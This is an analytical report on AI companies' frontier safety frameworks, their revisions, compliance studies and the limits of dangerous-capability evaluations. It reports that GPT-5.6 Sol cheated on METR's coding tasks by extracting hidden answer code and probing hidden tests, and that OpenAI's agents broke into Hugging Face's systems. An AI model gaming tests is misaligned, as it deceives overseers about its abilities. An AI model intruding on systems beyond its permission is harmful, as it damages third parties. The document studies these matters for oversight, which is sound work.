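OpenAI's central requirement is firmer. The company will not release a model with High capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, though it decides for itself what is sufficient. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of version 2 of the framework, claims that the company has strengthened the requirements behind this phrase. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on AI Lab Watch, objects that the phrase could describe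 the right standard for any dangerous model, and that OpenAI never explains how confident it needs to be.

Companies have a reasonable case for some of this vagueness, because they don't know what future models will be able to do or which safeguards will work, and a precise promise made too early could turn out to be useless. An outside audit can partly make up for loose wording by checking what the company does. G42 commits to one every year. In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic committed to a review roughly once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could confirm that the required people had signed the required reports without having to judge whether the model should have been released.

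### How the wording has changed

OpenAI called its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) a "living document" from the start, and METR lists plans for updating as a common element of these frameworks. A revision therefore doesn't break a promise in itself, but it matters if the new text allows more than the old one did, as it clearly does in several revisions.

| Framework | Earlier wording | Later wording |
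|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Commits to notify law enforcement "immediately" | "we may notify" |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Commits to have outside red teams test its safeguards | Makes no such commitment |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | Sets a threshold for AI research at acceleration of, for example, "2x" from 2020–2024 rates | Refers to acceleration from "historical rates" |
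| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | Names three councils that oversee decisions | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |
| OpenAI, December 2023 to April 2025 | Has independent outsiders audit its evaluations | Uses outsiders if it thinks a release warrants it |

xAI's change to its thresholds is more troubling because of when it happened. As Stelling and colleagues report, its draft contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. It had released Grok 4 the month before, and that model's results on cyberattack tests were above the thresholds in the draft. xAI may have had a good technical reason to abandon them, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either its changes or Google DeepMind's.

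Google DeepMind's revision was weak in some respects, but version 3.0 is the only one of the twelve frameworks that covers all four kinds of risk on SaferAI's list: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. A company can extend a framework to more risks while making its commitments on each vaguer.

OpenAI explained its April 2025 revision at greater length. It said, among other reasons, that it now released models more often and so needed tests it could repeat quickly, and that stronger models would require safeguards it had to plan well in advance. It removed the "low" and "medium" risk levels because they had played no part in its decisions.

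Critics disagreed about the result. AI Lab Watch welcomed the new attention to misaligned models inside the company, which the beta had covered in a single sentence. It called the weaker promise on outside audits "more honest" because, it alleged, OpenAI had ignored the stronger one. It also welcomed the removal of the category of unknown risks, but Stelling and colleagues regard this as a gap, because the beta had promised a dedicated effort to find new kinds of risk.

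Critics also disagreed about OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework. AI Lab Watch agreed with it, while *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another blog post, found OpenAI's reasons unconvincing. It accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but argued that this did not free OpenAI from responsibility. Dropping the risk made the framework less demanding, but whether that was a mistake depends on how dangerous persuasive models are.

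### Clauses about rivals

The same revision added a section allowing OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

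OpenAI's reason is that a careless rival raises the risk to the world whatever OpenAI does, so its own safeguards achieve less. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has similarly pointed out that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. According to Stelling and colleagues, other companies also judge risk relative to their rivals. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it consider how much risk a model adds to that from models competitors have already released.

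The argument that a release adds little risk is weaker when several companies use it. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year and each careless release adds 0.2 percentage points. Five companies could each say truthfully that their own release added little, even though the five releases together doubled the risk to 2%.

OpenAI's conditions offer some protection against this. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approves of them, even though its author doesn't trust the company to follow them, because it is better for OpenAI to announce that it is weakening its safeguards than to do so quietly. The requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the careless rival's sets only a low minimum if that rival's safeguards are weak. Meta's test has no such minimum, because it covers only threats that Meta's model uniquely enables, and a threat no longer qualifies once another model enables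 it too.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready was the best known of its kind, but version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy already included an exception. If another developer passed the same threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would be small.

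Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, went much further and, as Stelling and colleagues note, removed the company's unilateral pause commitments. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy relies instead on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and on Risk Reports.

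The case for the change is that one company's pause may achieve little if others continue, and might give a less careful developer the lead. In the race between two companies, pausing alone would leave Anthropic with the worst outcome. Some people may also prefer a limited promise that a company will keep over an absolute one that it will abandon under pressure.

However, the old promise was valuable because it didn't depend on what anyone else did. Version 3.0 keeps the commitment when Anthropic has a large lead, which is when pausing is easiest, and drops it when close rivals make cutting corners most tempting. Anthropic also has to judge how large its lead is, and outsiders can't easily check that when companies keep their best models to themselves for months. Transformer, a publication about AI, called its article on the new policy *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

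Roadmaps and risk reports could still be useful, because they may give outsiders more to examine than a promise about a situation that might never arise, and a company can be embarrassed when it falls behind a published plan. But a report doesn't halt development, so it only partly replaces a commitment to pause. Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's long public explanation of its decision with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind.

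### OpenAI's second framework and an unfinished revision

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says it may define catastrophic risk differently from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Anthropic had already published a separate compliance framework in December 2025.

OpenAI's commitments are now spread across two documents, the Preparedness Framework and a newer one. The Preparedness Framework no longer sets thresholds for persuasion or for nuclear and radiological weapons, but the newer document lists harmful manipulation, nuclear and radiological weapons, and loss of control among the risks it covers. A critic who scored only one document could therefore misjudge what the company has committed to.

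On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. It gave two main reasons: its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and its upcoming model Astra might have reached the framework's Critical threshold for cyberattack. OpenAI wanted the framework to cover training as well as release. According to Constantin, the company said the existing text no longer fitted the systems it was building.

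OpenAI released Astra before finishing the revision. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release under the existing framework. It began releasing the model two days later. The announcement's link for "the Preparedness Framework" still led to the April 2025 update. No new version seems to have appeared by early December.

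The wording of version 2 makes it difficult to say whether this broke a promise. OpenAI had written that it would halt development of a Critical model "until we have specified safeguards" that met a Critical standard, but not where it would specify them. OpenAI could argue that *Path to Astra* did so, since it describes protections against both malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions. A critic could answer that a list of safeguards for one model, published two days before its release, is hardly a standard. OpenAI had also written that it "expect[ed]" to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It did not do so, but it had stated only an expectation, not a commitment.

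OpenAI's current procedures go beyond its written framework. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before a model can advance from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It also describes training frontier models without live internet access. These measures are more concrete than much of version 2 of the framework, but they are current practice, which OpenAI can change without revising the framework. The post adds that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's decisions about whether the protections are sufficient.

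### Adaptation or weakening

One way to judge a revision is to check whether it allows something the earlier version prohibited. xAI can now wait before telling the police about a threat, and Anthropic can continue training in some cases where it previously had to pause. Both changes weaken the companies' commitments, even if there were good reasons for them. OpenAI, by contrast, took on a new obligation when it extended its framework to misaligned models in internal use.

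Weakening a commitment can still be sensible if something else now does the same job. Losing OpenAI's outside audit would matter little if the company had introduced another independent check on its test results. Google DeepMind replaced its "2x" with an adjective rather than a better measure of how fast AI research was accelerating. Publishing the reason for a change helps because others can dispute it, though a company can also argue well for a bad decision.

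If a company's safeguards should depend on what rivals do, the company should strengthen them when a rival finds better ones. The clauses that Stelling and colleagues quote from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta allow weaker safeguards when rivals are careless, but none requires a company to match a more careful rival.

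## Whether companies have kept their commitments

A company can break its promises without changing its framework. Researchers have checked compliance in most detail for the promises that AI companies began making to the White House in 2023, slightly before the frameworks appeared.

### The White House commitments

Seven companies signed the White House's eight voluntary AI commitments in July 2023, eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments included red-teaming their models, protecting the model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and publishing what the models can and can't do. The White House created no mechanism for checking whether the companies kept them.

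*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage of the original text. A company got a point only if it had itself published sufficient evidence by 31 December 2024. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. To get the point for "empowering" its trust and safety team, for example, a company had to identify the team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks.

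Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them. That is not very high for yes-or-no questions, since two people answering at random would agree half the time. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. The whole team discussed the disputed scores until it agreed.

Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of 30 points, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) took the top six places with scores of 67% or more, while no other company scored above 53%. The forum publishes guidance on carrying out such commitments, so membership may have helped. But its members also build the most capable models and have the resources to document what they do. Some other signatories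 barely develop models, and Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off date.

| White House commitment | Average score, 16 companies |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance of audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
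| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The score for watermarking is misleading because companies that made no audio or image models got the points automatically. Among the eight that made them, the average was still 84%. Wang and colleagues give two different averages for weight security, which ranks last under both. The difference is exactly accounted for by Palantir's score, which is 0% in their text and 100% in their table.

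Red-teaming is the commitment most relevant to pre-deployment evaluation, and companies did poorly on it. Only seven of the 16 had published sufficient evidence of internal red-teaming, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that theirs covered every risk named in the commitment. By contrast, all 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also helps them market the models.

The main problem with these scores is that an action a company doesn't disclose counts the same as one it never took. Suppose a company has done a share $p$ of what it promised and publishes evidence for a share $d$ of that. Its expected score is $p \times d$. A company could therefore score 50% by doing everything it promised and documenting half of it, or by doing half and documenting all of it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish such evidence. For the security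 of model weights, they also had a good reason not to, since detailed descriptions of their defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues respond that at least one company documented each of the security measures.

The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues accepted companies' own documents as evidence and gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta, for example, got its point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a company kept its promises, and high scores are only somewhat more reliable than low ones.

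### Who published a framework after Seoul

The central promise of the 2024 Seoul commitments, to publish a framework, is much easier to check. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories (60%) had done so. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts the other eight as having failed to honour their commitment, including all three Chinese signatories it names (MiniMax, Zhipu AI and 01.AI). Counting the related documents that METR lists for IBM and Samsung would raise compliance to 70%.

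Many companies had also fallen short by the original deadline, the summit in France in February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, found that most of the first sixteen signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met every component of the promise. But it credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, among others, with addressing biological weapons, cyberattack and deceptive models in their policies.

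A published framework is of limited use if outsiders can't tell when the company changes it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of the frameworks. For 64% of the material changes, someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, would not have learned both that the specific commitment had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30% if a vague mention of the general subject counts as disclosure.

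Companies also failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. In nine cases they replaced a file with a changed text under the same address or version label. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy of every revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2.

Zhu also reports that 75% of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. That figure is probably too high, because Zhu counted a commitment as weakened even if it became weaker in one respect and stronger in another. No other person coded the changes independently, and Zhu used a Claude model for the first round of coding. Claude's developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the sample. The exact percentages could easily shift, but even by the lenient figure, nearly a third of material changes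 went unmentioned.

### The AI Safety Index

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, covering much more than whether they kept particular promises. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, collected evidence until 3 June from company documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and its own survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. Scores run from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

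| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F |
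| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" means preparation for models that could match or exceed human abilities. Of the grades, the one for risk assessment is the best evidence of conduct, because it covers tests that companies have run rather than ones they have only promised. OpenAI scored highest in that area because it ran a broad set of tests and worked with outside testers in varied ways. xAI scored poorly partly because the reviewers found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, which an if-then commitment is supposed to provide.

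Only one of the index's 37 indicators covers compliance with the Seoul commitments, and some others concern things that most companies never promised, such as endorsing a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. An F therefore does not measure how many promises a company broke. On compliance itself, the index reports that Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) still had no published framework, and it recommends that Mistral, another Seoul signatory, publish a full one. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold.

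Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. These reviewers might well grade more harshly than other experts would, though this would affect the companies' grades more than their ranking. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers who publish their weights and leave safety controls to the businesses that use the models. That may explain some of Mistral's low marks, but a company that publishes its weights can also publish a framework.

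Company secrecy hampers the Future of Life Institute, as it does Wang and colleagues. The institute assumes that companies' official reports are true, and it admits that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Its survey helps a little, but only five of the nine companies answered in 2026. For the first time, xAI did not respond.

### Late documents and disputed duties

Individual cases show more clearly what companies say when someone accuses them of missing a duty.

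xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 that applied only to unspecified future models "not currently in development", as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline*, reports. The company had given itself until 10 May to publish a final version, and it missed the date without explaining why at the time. The final version came out only in August. This is as clear a breach as any, because xAI had named a date and anyone could check it.

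Google and OpenAI each faced criticism in spring 2025 over late or missing safety documents. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March but didn't publish its model card, a document similar to a system card, until April. It said the March release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, and said the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model.

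OpenAI's answer is better than Google's. The later version of the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than a company's best existing model, and OpenAI did not present GPT-4.1 as one. Google called its release experimental, but that doesn't reduce what the public can do with the model. If the label were enough to postpone a safety report, a company could postpone every report until after the period when the public most needs it.

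In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this rating also required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that its tests and its own experts had found no such ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

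Outsiders can't settle this from the published text. OpenAI wrote the ambiguous rule, decided how to read it, and ran the tests that made its reading favourable. The Midas Project complains that companies both write the standards and grade themselves against them. But its verdict also depends on one reading of the rule, so it is fairer to call the commitment disputed than broken.

### The people who carry out the promises

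To keep its safety commitments, a company needs staff with enough time and authority to test each model. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 17 August 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. If the report is correct, the closure came weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

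The next day, an OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin's article now includes OpenAI's denial and an admission that the publication should have sought comment before running the story.

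Both sides say that senior staff now lead the work on separate risk areas, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree about whether a preparedness team still exists in any meaningful sense. Constantin worries that no single team now looks at all the risks together, which would matter for an agent whose hacking skill becomes more dangerous when combined with autonomy. Officially, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group still reviews all the results together, but it depends on reports that others prepare.

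The change could have made testing worse, or it could have improved testing if specialists now work more closely with the engineers who build the models. To find out, an outsider would need to know how many people do the testing, how long they get before a release, and how often their objections delay one. OpenAI has promised outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees, which might eventually provide this information.

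### Why the effect remains uncertain

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., February 2026) concluded that the effectiveness of the frameworks "is uncertain" because they are recent, there is little public information about how companies apply them, no standard external audits exist, and companies have kept earlier pledges unevenly. Only the first of these problems will go away by itself. If companies continue to publish only what they choose and nobody audits them, outsiders could be nearly as uncertain in five years as they are now.

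Better information about compliance would still not show whether keeping commitments reduces harm. Wang and colleagues checked whether companies had acted, but not whether they would have done the same without a commitment or whether their actions made anyone safer.

Comparing the harm caused by companies with high and low scores wouldn't solve the problem, because the companies with the most dangerous models also tend to do the most safety work. OpenAI got the index's highest grade for risk assessment in July 2026, the same month its agents attacked Hugging Face, but this doesn't prove that its testing was useless.

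## How well tests measure dangerous capabilities

A company that runs every test it has promised can still underestimate what a model can do. The testers may fail to draw out its full ability, the tasks may be too easy to measure it, or the model may change after the test. Even an accurate score may be a poor guide to what people could do with the model in the real world.

### One model, two scores

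ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the benchmark's makers published two scores for the model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages the model's memory. The standard harness carried forward only the notes that Astra selected. The other harness used features that OpenAI had designed for its models, preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests, and condensed long conversations.

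| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with OpenAI's features and no reasoning effort than at maximum effort without them. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, so testers can't assume that spending more will bring them closer to a model's best performance.

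ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it allows a fair comparison between developers. For a release decision, though, what a determined user could get out of the model matters more. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect that the company had found in July, when the same two features raised the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. An outside tester might not have known, as OpenAI did, which features the models needed.

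Different harnesses can also distort comparisons between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% on a different harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. That comparison made Astra's score about thirteen times Sol's, but it was eight times Sol's when both used the standard harness.

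ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure dangerous capabilities, and the gap may be unusually large because the games depend heavily on remembering earlier turns. But an agent carrying out a long cyberattack also has to remember what it has already tried. A company that tested for such attacks with an unsuitable harness could conclude that a model was well below a threshold it had already crossed.

### When the tasks are too easy

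METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol this way, but the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it used intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted the cheating attempts.

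| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Scoring a cheating attempt as a success or a failure means assuming that the model could or could not have done the task honestly. Leaving the attempts out avoids this assumption but removes the data on several of the longest tasks, which raises the upper end of the interval to more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three numbers robust.

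METR still concluded that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own measurement contributed little to it. Relying on the trend is also least reliable when a model breaks it, which is when a warning would matter most.

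Even when there is no cheating, a test can find the limit of a model's ability only if it includes tasks the model often fails. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is running out of such tasks in hacking. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI allowed it only 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task.

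Without that limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. AISI therefore keeps the limit, which makes results comparable over time but, as AISI acknowledges, understates what the models can do.

### When the model changes after the test

AISI also tests models on simulated company networks. One, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack that runs from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

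In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. That difference alone is weak evidence of improvement because there were so few attempts. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better about 18% of the time by chance. But the newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that a later version of a model can change AISI's estimate of what the best models can do, even without a new release.

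A released model can also be less capable than the version that was tested. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on an Anthropic system card from November, Mowshowitz notes that METR had tested an early version of the underlying model that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released.

AISI's simulations are easier than many real targets because they have no active defenders and do not penalize the model for setting off alarms. They can also underestimate a model's abilities. Cooling Tower is meant to test attacks on industrial equipment, but in April Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came first, so its failure showed little about whether it could attack the equipment.

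### How much margin a threshold needs

New models can also become much more capable between one round of tests and the next. If a measured ability doubles every $d$ months and a company tests every $g$ months, the ability grows by a factor of $2^{g/d}$ between tests. With a doubling time of four months and a gap of six, that is

$$2^{6/4} \approx 2.8.$$

A company that wants safeguards in place before its models can do 20-hour tasks would therefore have to act when a test shows a time horizon of about seven hours.

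A doubling time of four months is realistic. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the time horizon for hacking had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and it puts METR's results for software at about 4.2 months. But three months earlier, AISI's estimate for hacking had been eight months. A company that relied on that earlier estimate would have allowed for growth of 1.7 times over six months, instead of 2.8 times. Two new models then exceeded both estimates. More frequent tests reduce the growth between tests. With a four-month doubling time, the three-month interval that Naver promises would also bring it down to 1.7 times.

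Measurement error adds to the margin. The upper end of METR's interval for Sol, using its normal method, was about 3.5 times its estimate. Combined with the growth between tests, that makes the margin a factor of about ten, so the company would have to act when a test showed two hours. A margin that wide would impose safeguards on many models that don't need them, so testing more often and more precisely would be better. Most thresholds, such as "meaningful counterfactual assistance", also have no units in which to set a margin.

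### Biology help in a real laboratory

Models now do better than experts on many written biology questions, but it is much less clear whether they help people do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial to test this.

The study had 153 participants from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, had only the internet. The other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

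Of the 77 people with access to the models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) without access. The models may have helped with parts of the work, since 68.8% of the people who had them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. Using all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that access to models multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval is consistent with anything from a modest reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

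The trial found no clear sign of danger but was too small to rule it out. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size would miss a real doubling of the odds of completion nearly two times in three.

The conditions were unrealistic in ways that could overstate or understate what an attacker could achieve. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as an attacker would. But many made poor use of the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. An attacker could also practise for longer than the study's eight weeks.

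The trial offers only limited reassurance that inexperience prevents misuse. In the group without AI, five of the 76 beginners finished the core tasks. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that inexperience is a weak protection because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that, in tests on a screen, access to models raised beginners' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to more than 17%, though one test of long written answers in virology showed no improvement. Anyone who relied on these results alone would have expected a much larger effect in the laboratory than Hong and colleagues found.

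Newer models might help more. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Its findings suggest that a lack of practical skill may have been less of an obstacle than it first seemed. In one task, 56 people with models had apparently asked for the right materials and only 12 produced the right DNA, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt. Among those 29, the success rate was 41%.

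Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the models often gave wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The trial is therefore weaker evidence about current models, but a beginner with a 2026 model still might not finish the whole process. Only another laboratory trial could show whether one would, and none with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early December.

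Such trials take a long time. In METR (2026), a researcher who helped run this one writes that it occupied a team of four for more than a year, during which four new frontier models came out. He proposes running trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that companies can repeat for every model. The trial cost $1.9 million, but finding people who could run it was a bigger obstacle than the money.

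People could still disagree about the danger even after a clear result. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold effect, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. This prediction is an informed guess that no experiment can check directly.

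### What a clean result proves

Suppose red-teamers try 300 times to get dangerous help from a model, and its safeguards hold every time. If the true chance of failure per attempt is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{300}$. The largest $p$ that still gives a 5% chance of this is the 95% upper bound:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \quad \text{so } p \approx 0.01.$$

The safeguards could therefore fail up to 1% of the time, or 10,000 times in a million similar uses. To lower that limit to one in a million, the testers would need about three million attempts without a failure.

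Expensive tests leave far more uncertainty. If a model fails all ten attempts at a simulated cyberattack, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%. An attacker who can afford to keep trying would need to succeed only once.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Testing 300 variations on one prompt provides much less information than testing 300 different attacks. Attackers also don't choose their prompts at random, and once they find one that works, they can reuse and share it. But a single failure may not lead to harm if monitoring catches the user afterwards, so testers have to check the safeguards together as well as separately.

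### Decisions by judgement

Companies used to be able to argue that the risk was low because models did worse than experts on biology questions. That argument no longer works, according to METR's account, because models now beat experts on most of these tests. Companies increasingly judge the risk by weighing several kinds of evidence, none of them conclusive.

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and said it held this view "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, it reached the same conclusion in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, partly because that model differed only modestly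 from Mythos 5.1 and had several of the same weaknesses.

In November, Anthropic asked teams of experts to use Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific projects. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new an idea was.

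Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but he wants to know what higher number would have changed the decision. He also complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel, though he thinks the decisions are usually good.

Judgement has advantages here because a fixed score would have hidden the model's poor sense of which ideas were new, which matters a great deal in deciding whether it can replace an expert. But the company that makes the judgement also wants to release the model. Comparing each model with the previous one is also risky, because ten successive improvements of 10% may each look modest but together make a model about 2.6 times as capable. Companies could reduce this risk by also comparing every new model with the same older one, and by stating before the tests which results would count as crossing the threshold.

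The evidence can also be too uncertain to support a confident answer either way. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures did not show AI doubling the pace of its development over a sustained period. Mowshowitz reports a later METR estimate that AI research inside Anthropic had sped up by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He argues that Anthropic therefore could not be confident that Mythos 5.2 was below its threshold for AI research. METR's estimate was for a different internal model, so it doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 had crossed the threshold, but it makes that hard to rule out with confidence.

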